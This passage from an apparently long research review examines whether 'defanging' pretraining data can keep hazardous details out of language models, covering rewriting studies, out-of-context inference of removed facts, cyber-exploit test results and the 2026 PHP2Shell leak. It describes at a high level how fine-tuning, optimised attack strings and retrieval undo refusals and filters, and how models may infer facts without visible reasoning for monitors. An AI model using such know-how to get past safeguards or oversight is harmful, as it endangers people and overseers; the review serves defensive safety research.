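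There is some reason to think that narrower filtering could work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, but a behaviour such as rudeness differs from a narrow piece of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small subset of documents, while a model can be toxic without knowing anything precise. Many operational details are similarly precise and rare. A gene sequence or the exact settings of a machine may appear in only a few documents, and a model is unlikely to produce them by chance.

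However, the low scores in these studies can't show how well removing only the hazardous details would work, because a defanged corpus keeps explanations from which a model may be able to infer those details. Researchers could test this by again using medicine as a harmless stand-in.

Researchers could, for example, remove the doses from medical text but keep the explanations of what each drug does and why too much of it is dangerous. They could then train a model on this text and test it separately on the drugs and the doses. Comparing its results with those of a model trained on unfiltered text and a model trained without medical text would show how much it still understood about the drugs and how many of the missing doses it could supply.

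Labelling would be the hardest part of extending such a test to real hazards. The sparse autoencoder provided features that respond to medical language, but it may have no feature that distinguishes an explanation from a usable instruction. Rathi and Radford warn that the features of small models may be too coarse for more realistic subjects. They also tried an easier method, giving every token the label of the sentence or document it came from, and the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. That works for medicine because many documents are mostly medical or mostly not. It would work less well for operational detail, which often appears in the same document, and sometimes the same sentence, as the explanation an editor wants to keep.

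## Rewriting hazardous passages instead of deleting them

Deleting a hazardous passage also deletes whatever it explained. An editor who rewrites the passage can try to keep the explanation, so rewriting is closer to defanging than any kind of filtering. Language models can now rewrite billions of words. Researchers have used them to reframe harmful web pages, remove private data and replace correct biology with nonsense, with very different results.

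### Turning harmful web pages into lessons

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested recontextualisation, which means rewriting a harmful passage so that it explains the danger instead of passing it on. They first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Under their scoring guide, a page scores 1 for mild swearing, 3 for a brief mention of weapons or self-harm, and 5 for promoting or teaching illegal acts. An OpenAI model scored a sample of pages, and the team used about 10,000 of these scores to train a small classifier. Each page in the corpus then got the higher of the scores from this classifier and Qwen 2.5-7B, a larger open-weight model.

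Some of the other models the team tried as scorers flagged hazards in harmless pages. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure", apparently because the article included a joke about the sun. The team still chose this model for rewriting because it was fast and wrote fluently.

The researchers needed several attempts to get useful rewrites. When they asked a larger Llama model for a high-level summary without explicit details, it often skipped important points. Results improved when they asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud to young students. They told the model to keep every idea, explain why the sensitive ones were sensitive, and make each sentence safe on its own. They also wrote variants of the prompt for other formats, such as podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations between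 a parent and a child, and used a randomly chosen variant for each page. The resulting corpus, SafeWeb, has more than 100 billion tokens.

One published example rewrites a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, as a conversation between a child and a parent. The child asks about the picture, and the parent explains what lynching was and connects it with racism. The opening of the conversation omits the city and the year and adds a detail that isn't on the original page, people hanging from trees. Similar changes to a technical text could remove a fact that defenders need or introduce a false one.

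Making each sentence safe on its own also gives less protection in technical text than in hateful text, because instructions can be dangerous together even when no single sentence is. The prompts also require text suitable for middle school students, which would leave out much of what a security engineer or virologist needs.

The team rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 as explanations. It had a model turn the worst pages, scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A model then turned such dialogues into short moral lessons. A page of instructions for a cyberattack would therefore become a refusal with an explanation of why such attacks are wrong. A defanged version would instead explain how the attack works and how to stop it.

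### The effect on harmful answers

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this text and taught them all to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can wear away a model's refusals. Before the maths training, all the models refused almost every harmful request. Afterwards they differed:

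| Training text | Harmful requests answered | Trivia questions correct | Average of nine general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% | 35.2% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 34.6% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 33.0% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not given | not given |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 33.3% | 42.9% |

The rewritten pages lowered the rate of harmful answers by 10.2 percentage points compared with safe pages alone, but by only 5.2 points compared with ordinary web text. The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, also depends on the refusals, the moral lessons and a marker for unsafe text.

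These figures measure how readily a model complies with harmful requests, not its knowledge. An automatic grader judged whether each answer was a clear example of the requested harm, but it was not instructed to check whether the content was correct. A model could therefore fail by giving useless instructions, and it would pass by refusing even if it could have given accurate ones.

The refusals are not very durable either. After Li, Tang and colleagues (*Beyond Safe Data*, 2026) fine-tuned the released model on harmful examples, it complied with more than 75% of the harmful requests in their test.

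### When to introduce the rewritten text

Maini and colleagues mixed in the rewritten text from the start of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, compared different starting points. The group trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of the training, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model was trained only on safe text.

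With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths problems, the model that started at 20% had the best results.

The researchers also trained models on harmful pages in which they had inserted a special marker token at random, at about 5% of positions. This deliberately creates the kind of danger signal that a model might learn by accident from the brackets in defanged links. As the model writes an answer, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps ten possible continuations, estimates how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely. With SafeBeam, introducing everything at the start of training usually worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn which text the marker goes with. However,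 starting 20% or 60% of the way through worked better against an attack that adds a specially optimised string of characters to a request.

A marker can steer a model away from harmful answers, but the model can still learn the harmful content because those pages stay in the training text. The effects of timing and quantity are also hard to separate in this study, since an earlier start means more rewritten text. However, the researchers point out that the models trained on the most rewritten text were not consistently the safest.

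The trivia scores are more relevant to defanging than the refusals. The model trained on the added text from the beginning answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, against 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. This suggests that the added text contained facts that deletion would have lost. But in the earlier experiment, adding rewritten pages lowered the trivia score slightly, from 34.6% to 33.0%, so it is unclear how much factual knowledge survives rewriting.

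An editor can also leave the harmful page as it is and add a comment. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents in a corpus, guided by a written set of values. The selected documents included every one that Maini's classifier scored 3 or higher, and an equal amount of harmless text. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Adding reflections from the start of pretraining made the models better at following the written values and handling unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding them only in the last stage of pretraining worked at least as well for resisting attempts to trick a model into harmful answers.

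Both studies suggest that developers can add some kinds of safety text fairly late. They would still have to exclude the hazardous details from the start, since token filtering lost most of its effect when Rathi and Radford started it partway through training. A developer could leave out hazardous documents at first and add defanged versions later.

### Google DeepMind's Generative Data Refinement

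Maini's prompts produce a new text on the same subject, often in a different format. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, a study from Google DeepMind, instead aimed to change each item as little as possible. If $x$ is the original text and $y$ the rewritten one, the goal is to

$$\text{minimise } \Delta(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(y) = 1$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much the text has changed, and $h$ equals 1 if the new text meets some requirement, such as containing no private data. In practice, the team instructed a language model to rewrite text this way. Defanging fits the same formula, with the requirement that the text contain no operational detail.

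In one test, the team generated more than 20,000 sentences covering 108 kinds of private data, such as driving licence numbers. They also put many of the same numbers into harmless sentences, for example as scientific measurements. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 removed 99% of the private items, while a commercial detection service that relies mostly on fixed patterns caught 53%. When Gemini changed a number, it was right to do so about 80% of the time, compared with 52% for the service. Gemini could use the rest of the sentence to judge whether a number was private, and a defanging editor would also need to do this.

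Another test comes even closer to defanging. The researchers had a model invent 10,000 companies, each with a current chief executive, whose name was public, and an incoming one, whose name was private. They then fine-tuned small models on different versions of the company profiles and asked them for both kinds of fact:

| Version of the profiles | Public facts correct | Private facts correct |
|---|---|---|
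| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Edited by the commercial service | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The commercial service removed people's names whether or not they were private. The language model removed only the private ones, and the model trained on its output kept most of the public knowledge. This is good evidence that an editor can take out a chosen detail without destroying the facts around it. However, a reader can sometimes deduce a missing technical step from the surrounding text, while nobody can deduce an invented person's name from the rest of a company profile. The researchers could also state in a sentence which names were private, and such a rule would be much harder to write for operational detail.

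The team also rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously offensive section of the web forum 4chan. An automatic scoring tool rated the originals 0.19 for toxicity on average and the rewritten versions 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini invented. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten messages scored 92% on a quiz about facts from the originals. That score may overstate how many facts survived, because the prompt that asked Gemini to clean up the messages also asked it to find the facts in them and write the questions. Any fact that Gemini overlooked could be missing from both the rewritten messages and the quiz.

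Mistakes matter more in program code. The method's results mostly matched experts' labels on 1.2 million lines of code. The model sometimes replaced placeholders that were already safe. More rarely, it replaced the name of a variable, which can break a program. Software can often detect such errors automatically, but no equivalent check exists for a laboratory protocol or an account of an attack.

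Rewriting also takes far more computation than filtering. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, refining a dataset takes about a third as much computation as training a model on it, while the two-stage filter of O'Brien and colleagues takes less than 1%. But a developer can reuse the refined data, and a smaller model may be good enough. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, Google's small Flash 8B model did better than Gemini Pro 1.5 at finding private data. A developer could also use a low-compute filter to find suspicious documents and rewrite only those. If they made up about a tenth of the text, rewriting would take around 3% as much computation as training in the worst case.

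### Replacing correct biology with wrong facts

O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen their filter by adding text that gets hazardous biology wrong, which they did not expect to teach a model the real biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite a collection of papers on hazardous biology in two ways. In the subtler version, it changed numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms and genes, but kept the text plausible to a non-expert. In the stronger version, it kept each paragraph's subject but replaced the information with misplaced terms from school cell biology, so that one passage described the anthrax bacterium as a virus. The researchers mixed these texts into the final phase of training.

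Training filtered models on false documents did not clearly work better than filtering alone. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on real papers, the models trained on false documents seemed to learn slightly more slowly, at least on multiple-choice questions. But training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-biology questions. This surprised the researchers, since Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with artificial documents.

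O'Brien and colleagues offer two speculative explanations, neither of which they tested. Scores may have risen because the false text still looked like biology, which could have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions. The false beliefs may have failed to take hold because Claude rewrote the documents one at a time, so the errors in one probably did not match the errors in another, and the models had no consistent false account to learn.

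Defanging would leave facts out instead of falsifying them, so this failure isn't direct evidence against it. Falsification would be a poor choice for defenders anyway, because a model that confidently gave false information about biology could mislead a doctor or a vaccine researcher. But the higher scores point to a measurement problem. If even nonsense about biology can raise a model's score on the proxy benchmark, accurate explanations probably can too, so a higher score after training on defanged text would not prove that the editor had missed something dangerous.

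### Whether models need to see harmful text

Maini and colleagues' model answered more harmful requests when trained only on safe pages than when trained on ordinary web text. They concluded that a model never trained on harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues reached a similar view in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that filtering out harmful text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to trick, and suspected that models need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

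This seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' own success in filtering out hazardous biology. They reply that exposure helps with tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, but not with precise knowledge, which a model gets only from the few documents that contain it.

To find support for the idea that filtering is weak against propensities, the researchers compared two of Maini's released models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into giving harmful answers, and it was much easier to mislead with prompts that contained several examples. These results fit the idea, but both models are small, and the researchers warn against assuming that large ones would behave the same way.

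The two sides mostly measured different things, so both could be right. Maini's group tested whether models would comply, while O'Brien's group tested whether they knew the answer. Even to learn to refuse, a model may not always need exposure to hazardous text. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered one, though it only had to recognise a broad subject.

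The experiment by Minder and colleagues suggests that exposure to harmful text is not enough either. Models trained on harmful documents with added reflections resisted trickery better than a filtered model, and also better than an ordinary model trained on the same documents without reflections. The reflections seem to have helped more than the harmful text did. If so, explaining a hazard without the operational details might give a model much of what it needs to respond sensibly.

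### Keeping the concept and losing the detail

In the closest comparison of rewriting with filtering, Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects so that they could control everything a model read. A statement that starts with a drug and gives heart failure as its effect counts as safe, because patients need such warnings. A statement that starts with heart failure and names a drug that causes it counts as harmful, because it answers a poisoner's question. The researchers trained 135-million-parameter models on several versions of this text, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then tried to undo the refusals.

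With the harmful statements filtered out, the models still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time under one kind of attack and 43.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, apparently because they could reverse the warnings that remained. Rewriting the harmful statements to describe the outcome as dangerous raised these rates to 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

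This result is discouraging for rewriting that only adds warnings. It is weaker evidence about defanging, because the rewriting was meant to change how the text presented a danger, and the warnings that named each drug and its harmful effect stayed in the corpus. The models were also tiny, and a single fact served as both the concept and the detail, whereas in a real text on poisoning, an editor could keep the warning about a drug and remove the dose.

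Other work from 2026 has moved away from removing knowledge. Li, Tang and colleagues added a short safety verdict after every passage, which cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses one model to judge continuations of unsafe passages and another to rewrite them, so that the model being trained learns to steer towards safe text. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) examines whether a small model with safety built into its pretraining can pass that behaviour to a larger ordinary one. This could save money, but it would not make the larger model forget hazardous details it had already learned.

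*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its method keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and trains the model to use it only when a special marker is present. The operator's software controls the marker. This could suit a company that wants to give vetted users fuller answers. It offers much less protection in an open-weight model because users run the software themselves.

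None of these studies rewrites technical text to keep a concept but remove its working details, then tests separately whether the trained model learned the concept and whether it learned the details. Google DeepMind's work with invented companies comes closest, but the detail there was a name. The studies also don't show how often a rewriting model would leave in a hazardous detail. The model might even add one, because a model capable enough to explain a dangerous technique well may have learned more about it than the original page contains. Llama's rewrite of the Duluth postcard shows that a rewriting model can introduce things that weren't in the source.

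## Whether a model can work out what was left out

Rewriting a passage leaves the explanation in place, and a reader can sometimes use it to work out the missing detail. Some participants at the Geneva meeting on the bird flu papers thought a knowledgeable scientist could do this without much difficulty. The proposal's third premise is that a language model can't do it. That premise would be wrong if a model could infer the detail during training, by combining hints from many documents, or work it out later, when someone asks, by reasoning step by step or testing its guesses on a real program.

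### Inferring a fact that no document states

Out-of-context reasoning means using hints scattered across the training text to infer something the text never states. It is "out of context" because none of the hints are in the model's context window when it answers. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied it with redaction in mind in *Connecting the Dots*. They pointed out that a developer could delete every statement of a hazardous fact and still leave evidence of it, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

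In their best-known experiment, the researchers hid the identity of a city, Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements about how far "City 50337" was from well-known cities, and in which direction. One statement put it 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from Paris, so the model couldn't just pick a neighbour. The statements didn't name the hidden city or include any other facts about it. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, what country it was in and what people ate there.

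Each fine-tuned model had to learn five hidden cities at once, from about 5,000 statements per city. Ten GPT-3.5 models trained this way named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose a local food from a list whose wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one an average probability of 57%.

Leaving out the city's name didn't hide which city it was, because a few distances are usually enough to locate it. The distance from Sydney places the city somewhere on a large circle. A second distance narrows that to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually rules out one of them. GPT-3.5 had already learned in pretraining which city is at the remaining point.

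The researchers call the hidden fact $z$. One process, $\varphi_T$, turns it into training documents, and another, $\varphi_E$, turns it into test questions:

$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

The questions $Q$ look nothing like the documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$, so a model can answer them well only if it has inferred $z$. In a defanged corpus, $z$ would be the removed detail and the documents would be the explanations the editor kept.

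The team built five tasks of this kind:

| Hidden fact | Training text | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which city a numbered place is | Distances and directions to known cities | Named the city 56% of the time |
| How biased a coin is | Results of coin flips | Low accuracy, but the answers of 22 out of 24 models showed whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time |
| What a mathematical function does | Inputs and outputs | Defined most of the simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
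| Which two functions are in use, with no names to refer to them | Groups of three inputs and outputs | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of the variables are odd or even | Gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |

The coin task shows that the models combined evidence from many documents, because telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

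GPT-3.5 was also tested with up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt, without being allowed to reason in writing. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on three. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden facts during training, and weren't just recalling the documents when asked a question. Nobody could have caught the inference by reading the training documents, because none contained the fact, or by reading the models' reasoning, because they didn't write any.

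### How reliable the inference is

Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question, especially for more complex hidden facts. The models were also weak at combining two inferred facts. They beat the baseline by 6% when applying one inferred function after another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two.

This weakness matters for defanging because a defanged procedure is often missing several details, and a model has to get all of them right. A model with an independent 56% chance of inferring each of five details would get all five right only about 6% of the time ($0.56^5 \approx 0.055$). Real details usually aren't independent, since getting one right can help with the next, so the true figure could be a lot higher. But removing several details should still protect a text better than removing one.

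More capable models will probably be better at working out what was left out. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so it seems to have been better at inference and not only at learning the text. The researchers warn that the two models may differ in other ways, including how OpenAI fine-tunes them. They also thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage such inferences in cases that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so that assessment is out of date.

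It's also unclear how well the results carry over to pretraining. The team trained its models on thousands of statements about a few hidden facts and almost nothing else. In a real corpus, hints about a missing detail would be fewer and scattered among irrelevant documents, but they would also come in many more forms, which the researchers think could help a model.

An editor also can't assume that a model will use a fact only in the direction the text presents it. GPT-3.5, trained only to go from a function's inputs to its outputs, could often work out which input had produced a given output. Earlier research found that models usually fail at such reversals when the facts are arbitrary, such as which invented person wrote which invented book. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that their models succeeded because the functions were simple and the models could already invert functions. The tiny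 models in Li, Tang and colleagues' drug experiment apparently managed a similar reversal.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model that has only read a description of something can recognise an example of it. This is abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any sample replies. Pangolin always answered in German, Albatross answered only "yes" or "no" and was always wrong, and Axolotl used words beginning with vowels.

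The researchers then showed the models replies in one chatbot's style, presented as the model's own, and asked each model for its name and how it behaved. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin from its German replies. Otherwise, both models struggled to name the right chatbot, and GPT-4o was less likely to name Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. So the link from description to example was weak, even with only three chatbots to choose from.

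A second experiment is more worrying for defanging. The researchers trained GPT-4o on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A version that had already been trained on the descriptions learned the style better than one that hadn't. If this holds for technical text, a model that has learned a concept from defanged documents might need fewer examples to learn the missing detail later. This is only a hint, though, because learning to use words that begin with vowels is very different from learning a technical procedure.

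### Which gaps a model can fill

The city experiment worked because the remaining text determined the missing fact. Other facts are much more arbitrary, such as the invented chief executives' names in Google DeepMind's experiment. Gene sequences are also hard to guess. Each position holds one of four letters, so even a stretch of 20 letters has $4^{20}$ possible versions, or about 1.1 trillion. This overstates the difficulty, because real sequences aren't random and related organisms have similar ones. But a description of what a gene does doesn't determine most of its sequence.

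Many technical details can be partly worked out from other information. For example, a model that had never seen the dose of a particular medicine could probably guess the right range from the doses of similar ones. Whether that guess is close enough depends on how precise the number has to be. To hide such a detail, an editor would also have to remove some of the surrounding information, including things that a doctor or defender needs.

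Other hazards depend more on skill than on any particular fact. Someone writing an exploit needs to be able to read code, understand what a program does with unexpected input, and fix their attempt when it fails. Programmers need the same skills to find and fix bugs. Removing one exploit from the training text doesn't remove these skills, and a sufficiently skilled model could write another.

A model with a copy of the program can also test its attempts, so it doesn't have to get everything right from memory. Laboratory work gives slower and more ambiguous feedback, and a model without equipment can't do it alone. This is one reason to expect defanging to work better for biology than for software, at least when the missing detail is arbitrary.

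### Attack skills from general ability

Anthropic's recent models provide some evidence of how much attack skill comes from general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) reports test results for Claude Opus 5. The company hadn't deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes the model's skill at them to general improvements. The card compares Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, which is better at cyberattacks overall.

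In one test, the models had to find flaws in about 830 targets from 228 open-source software projects and start building exploits for them. They got a starting point in the code but no clues about any particular flaw. A model scored 0.2 for making a program crash in a way that revealed a memory error, and up to 1.0 for taking control of what the program did next. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80%, but it reached the top score on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

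Those last two numbers are small, so chance could explain some of the difference. The same pattern was much clearer in a test on the Firefox browser. Each model made 250 attempts to turn known crashes into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences missing. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 218 attempts and Mythos 5 in 225, but Opus 5 finished only 131 exploits, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

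Opus 5, which had no special training, understood the flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but was much worse at producing working attacks. That is roughly how a defanged model should perform, but the comparison isn't a controlled test of defanging, because differences in the two models' sizes, training data or training methods could all have contributed to the gap.

Leaving cyber tasks out of a model's training is also very different from removing text about attacks. A model trained on cyber tasks practises them and is rewarded for succeeding. Opus 5 was not deliberately given this practice, but it still learned from public web text, and the only cleaning methods Anthropic names are general ones such as removing duplicates, so it has probably read a great many exploits. A model trained on defanged text would have read explanations of attacks without the exploits, and might or might not have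 had the practice.

The results are also discouraging in absolute terms. The previous model, Opus 4.8, finished only 22 of the 250 Firefox exploits, so Opus 5 did about six times as well without deliberate training on cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. The early version completed one attack from start to finish in 8 out of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small, poorly secured company networks once inside. The simulations had no human defenders and were built around common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Exploiting such weaknesses takes persistence and good judgement more than secret details.

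General ability doesn't improve every attack skill equally. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model released in June, Anthropic again attributes the model's cyber skills to general improvements, but it calls this only "likely" and didn't run an experiment to check. Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most of the cyber tests, but worse at reproducing known flaws from a description (52.7%, against 65.2%). It also produced no complete exploit in any of the tests.

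Researchers could test whether a model can work out missing exploits by training two models on the same text, with the working exploits removed for one of them. If both were equally good at writing exploits, the model trained without them must have learned the skill from ordinary code and explanations. Small models can't write these exploits at all, so both models would have to be large, which would make the experiment expensive.

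### From a description or a patch to a working attack

Defenders need descriptions of flaws and the patches that fix them, so a defanged corpus would keep both. Anthropic's tests give some idea of what a capable model can do with this material. The company switched off the safeguards that would normally block such requests for all of these tests.

The description test covers 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model gets a general description of each flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. Sonnet 5 triggered 52.7% of the flaws on the first attempt, and Opus 4.8 triggered 78.1%. Anthropic dropped this test for Opus 5 because the best models were close to the maximum score.

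Removing the triggering input but keeping the description achieves little against models this good, at least when the program's code is available. The models' training data may have covered some of these flaws, so part of their success could be memory, but they probably hadn't memorised most of the 1,507 triggering inputs.

Going from a patch to a full exploit is harder. In another test, the models got a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, together with the patch that fixed the flaw. The test used 41 recent flaws, with the software's standard protections switched on. Each model made five attempts at each flaw in two different set-ups, or 410 attempts in all. The table compares the number of complete exploits in this test with the numbers in the Firefox test and the test without clues:

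| What the model gets | Number of targets or attempts | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clues about the flaw | About 830 targets | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| The patch | 410 attempts | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Known crashes | 250 attempts | 0 | 22 | 131 | 221 |

Without clues, Opus 5 produced complete exploits for fewer than 1% of targets. It produced them in 24% of attempts when given a patch and 52% when given known crashes. The clues probably account for some of this difference, but the table doesn't show how much. The tests used different software and different definitions of a complete exploit, and some targets in the test without clues may not have contained a fully exploitable flaw. To measure how much a patch helps, researchers would have to test the same model on the same flaws with and without the patch.

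Across the rows, the same patches were very useful to Opus 5 but almost useless to Sonnet 5 and to Opus 4.8, the version of Opus just before it. An editor who decided in early 2026 that patches were safe to keep, because models couldn't turn them into attacks, would have been wrong by July. The decision would also be hard to reverse for any open-weight model already trained on that text.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

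A recent case shows how quickly attackers fill in missing details outside a test. PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026 its developers were preparing fixes for two serious flaws, later nicknamed PHP2Shell, and planned to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready.

According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the project had known about one of the flaws since a security audit in 2024. The developers couldn't agree on how to fix it, and the work stalled partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on someone else's server. Both flaws got serious attention in August 2026, after an outside review by AI companies. By October the developers were warning that attackers could run code on a web server without logging in. So the project had understood one flaw for about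 two years before somebody worked out how to use it to run code.

News of the two PHP flaws leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned announcement. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) describes a forum post that revealed the flaws' existence, supposed severity and announcement date. Posts elsewhere added their official identifiers and said that they affected every version since PHP 5. The security company watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user later said they hadn't known about the embargo.

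These facts were enough for website owners to know they should prepare, but they gave attackers little to work with. The fixes revealed more, because PHP's code is public and anyone could compare the old and new versions. The developers released the fixes on 21 October, a day early, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

Some attackers didn't need the leak or the fixes. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws date from 17 October. These attackers may have found the flaws themselves or heard about them from someone who already knew. Mass activity began only after the fixes came out.

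By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). People were sharing exploit code on social media, but experts said most of it worked only in laboratory conditions, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026). A standard protection on real servers stopped it. By 23 October, two days after the fixes came out, the security company VulnCheck had found a way past that protection. It said developing the technique was "far from trivial" and that it knew of no other public or commercial exploit that did the same.

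At least one group of attackers seems to have succeeded. In *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), the security company Dream describes 24 hacked firewalls, most of them attacked on 23 and 24 October. Dream believes the attackers were Chinese, wrote their own exploit for that type of firewall, and combined it with a second flaw to take full control. It also found signs that they had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, but these signs don't establish that a model helped write the exploit. Another company, GreyNoise, had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October.

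The case suggests that attackers who have no working exploit to copy are slowed down even when the flaw is public. It can't show how much time the fixes saved attackers, because some had started earlier. About 41 million PHP services were still running vulnerable versions on 22 October, and the many people attacking them with copied code mostly failed. The few who succeeded had the skill to write what was missing. Opus 5 showed some of that skill in the Chrome test, where it turned patches into working exploits despite similar protections. If models like it become available without safeguards, many more attackers will be able to write the missing parts.

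## Restoring removed detail through retrieval or further training

Even if a model can't infer a missing detail, a user can paste in a document that contains it, a search tool can find one, or someone can train the model further on text that the editor left out. The proposal's fourth premise is that none of this happens. The developer of a closed model can do a lot to make that premise true, but the developer of an open-weight model can only make the detail harder to restore.

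### Reading the answer off the page

O'Brien and colleagues tested retrieval with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked for ones that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The models answered the questions closed-book (without the abstract) and open-book (with it).

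The filtered models did well on the open-book test because they could still find an answer in a passage, even though filtering had kept the facts out of their parameters. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise warns that curating the training data doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

One added safeguard, circuit breaking, did reduce the open-book scores. This short extra round of training keeps the model's internal activity the same on harmless text but pushes it far from its original pattern on hazardous text, so the model can no longer process the hazardous text properly. Filtered models with circuit breaking answered badly even when they were given the abstract. A vaccine researcher who asked such a model to summarise a paper could get equally poor help.

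Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out. When O'Brien and colleagues combined further training on biology papers with the open-book questions, every defence they tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can likewise train it further and give it relevant text to consult.

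The researchers point out that a person with a search tool could have read the same page without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for their own test, because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. It is less convincing when the information is spread across dozens of long papers, or when the reader needs help applying it. The open-book test didn't cover either case, because the models got one short, relevant passage and only had to choose an answer.

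A model trained without a whole subject might struggle with a difficult methods paper because it lacks the background. A model trained on defanged text would keep that background, so if it found the missing detail in a document, it would already know what the detail was for. Retrieval could therefore probably undo defanging more easily than the filtering in these experiments.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford worry that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples supplied by a search tool. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that didn't know the subject would have to reason about it at length in writing, which gives monitoring programs more chances to catch it. A model trained on defanged text would have less to work out, so it would write less of its reasoning down, and people running an open-weight model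 may not monitor it at all.

### How much further training it takes

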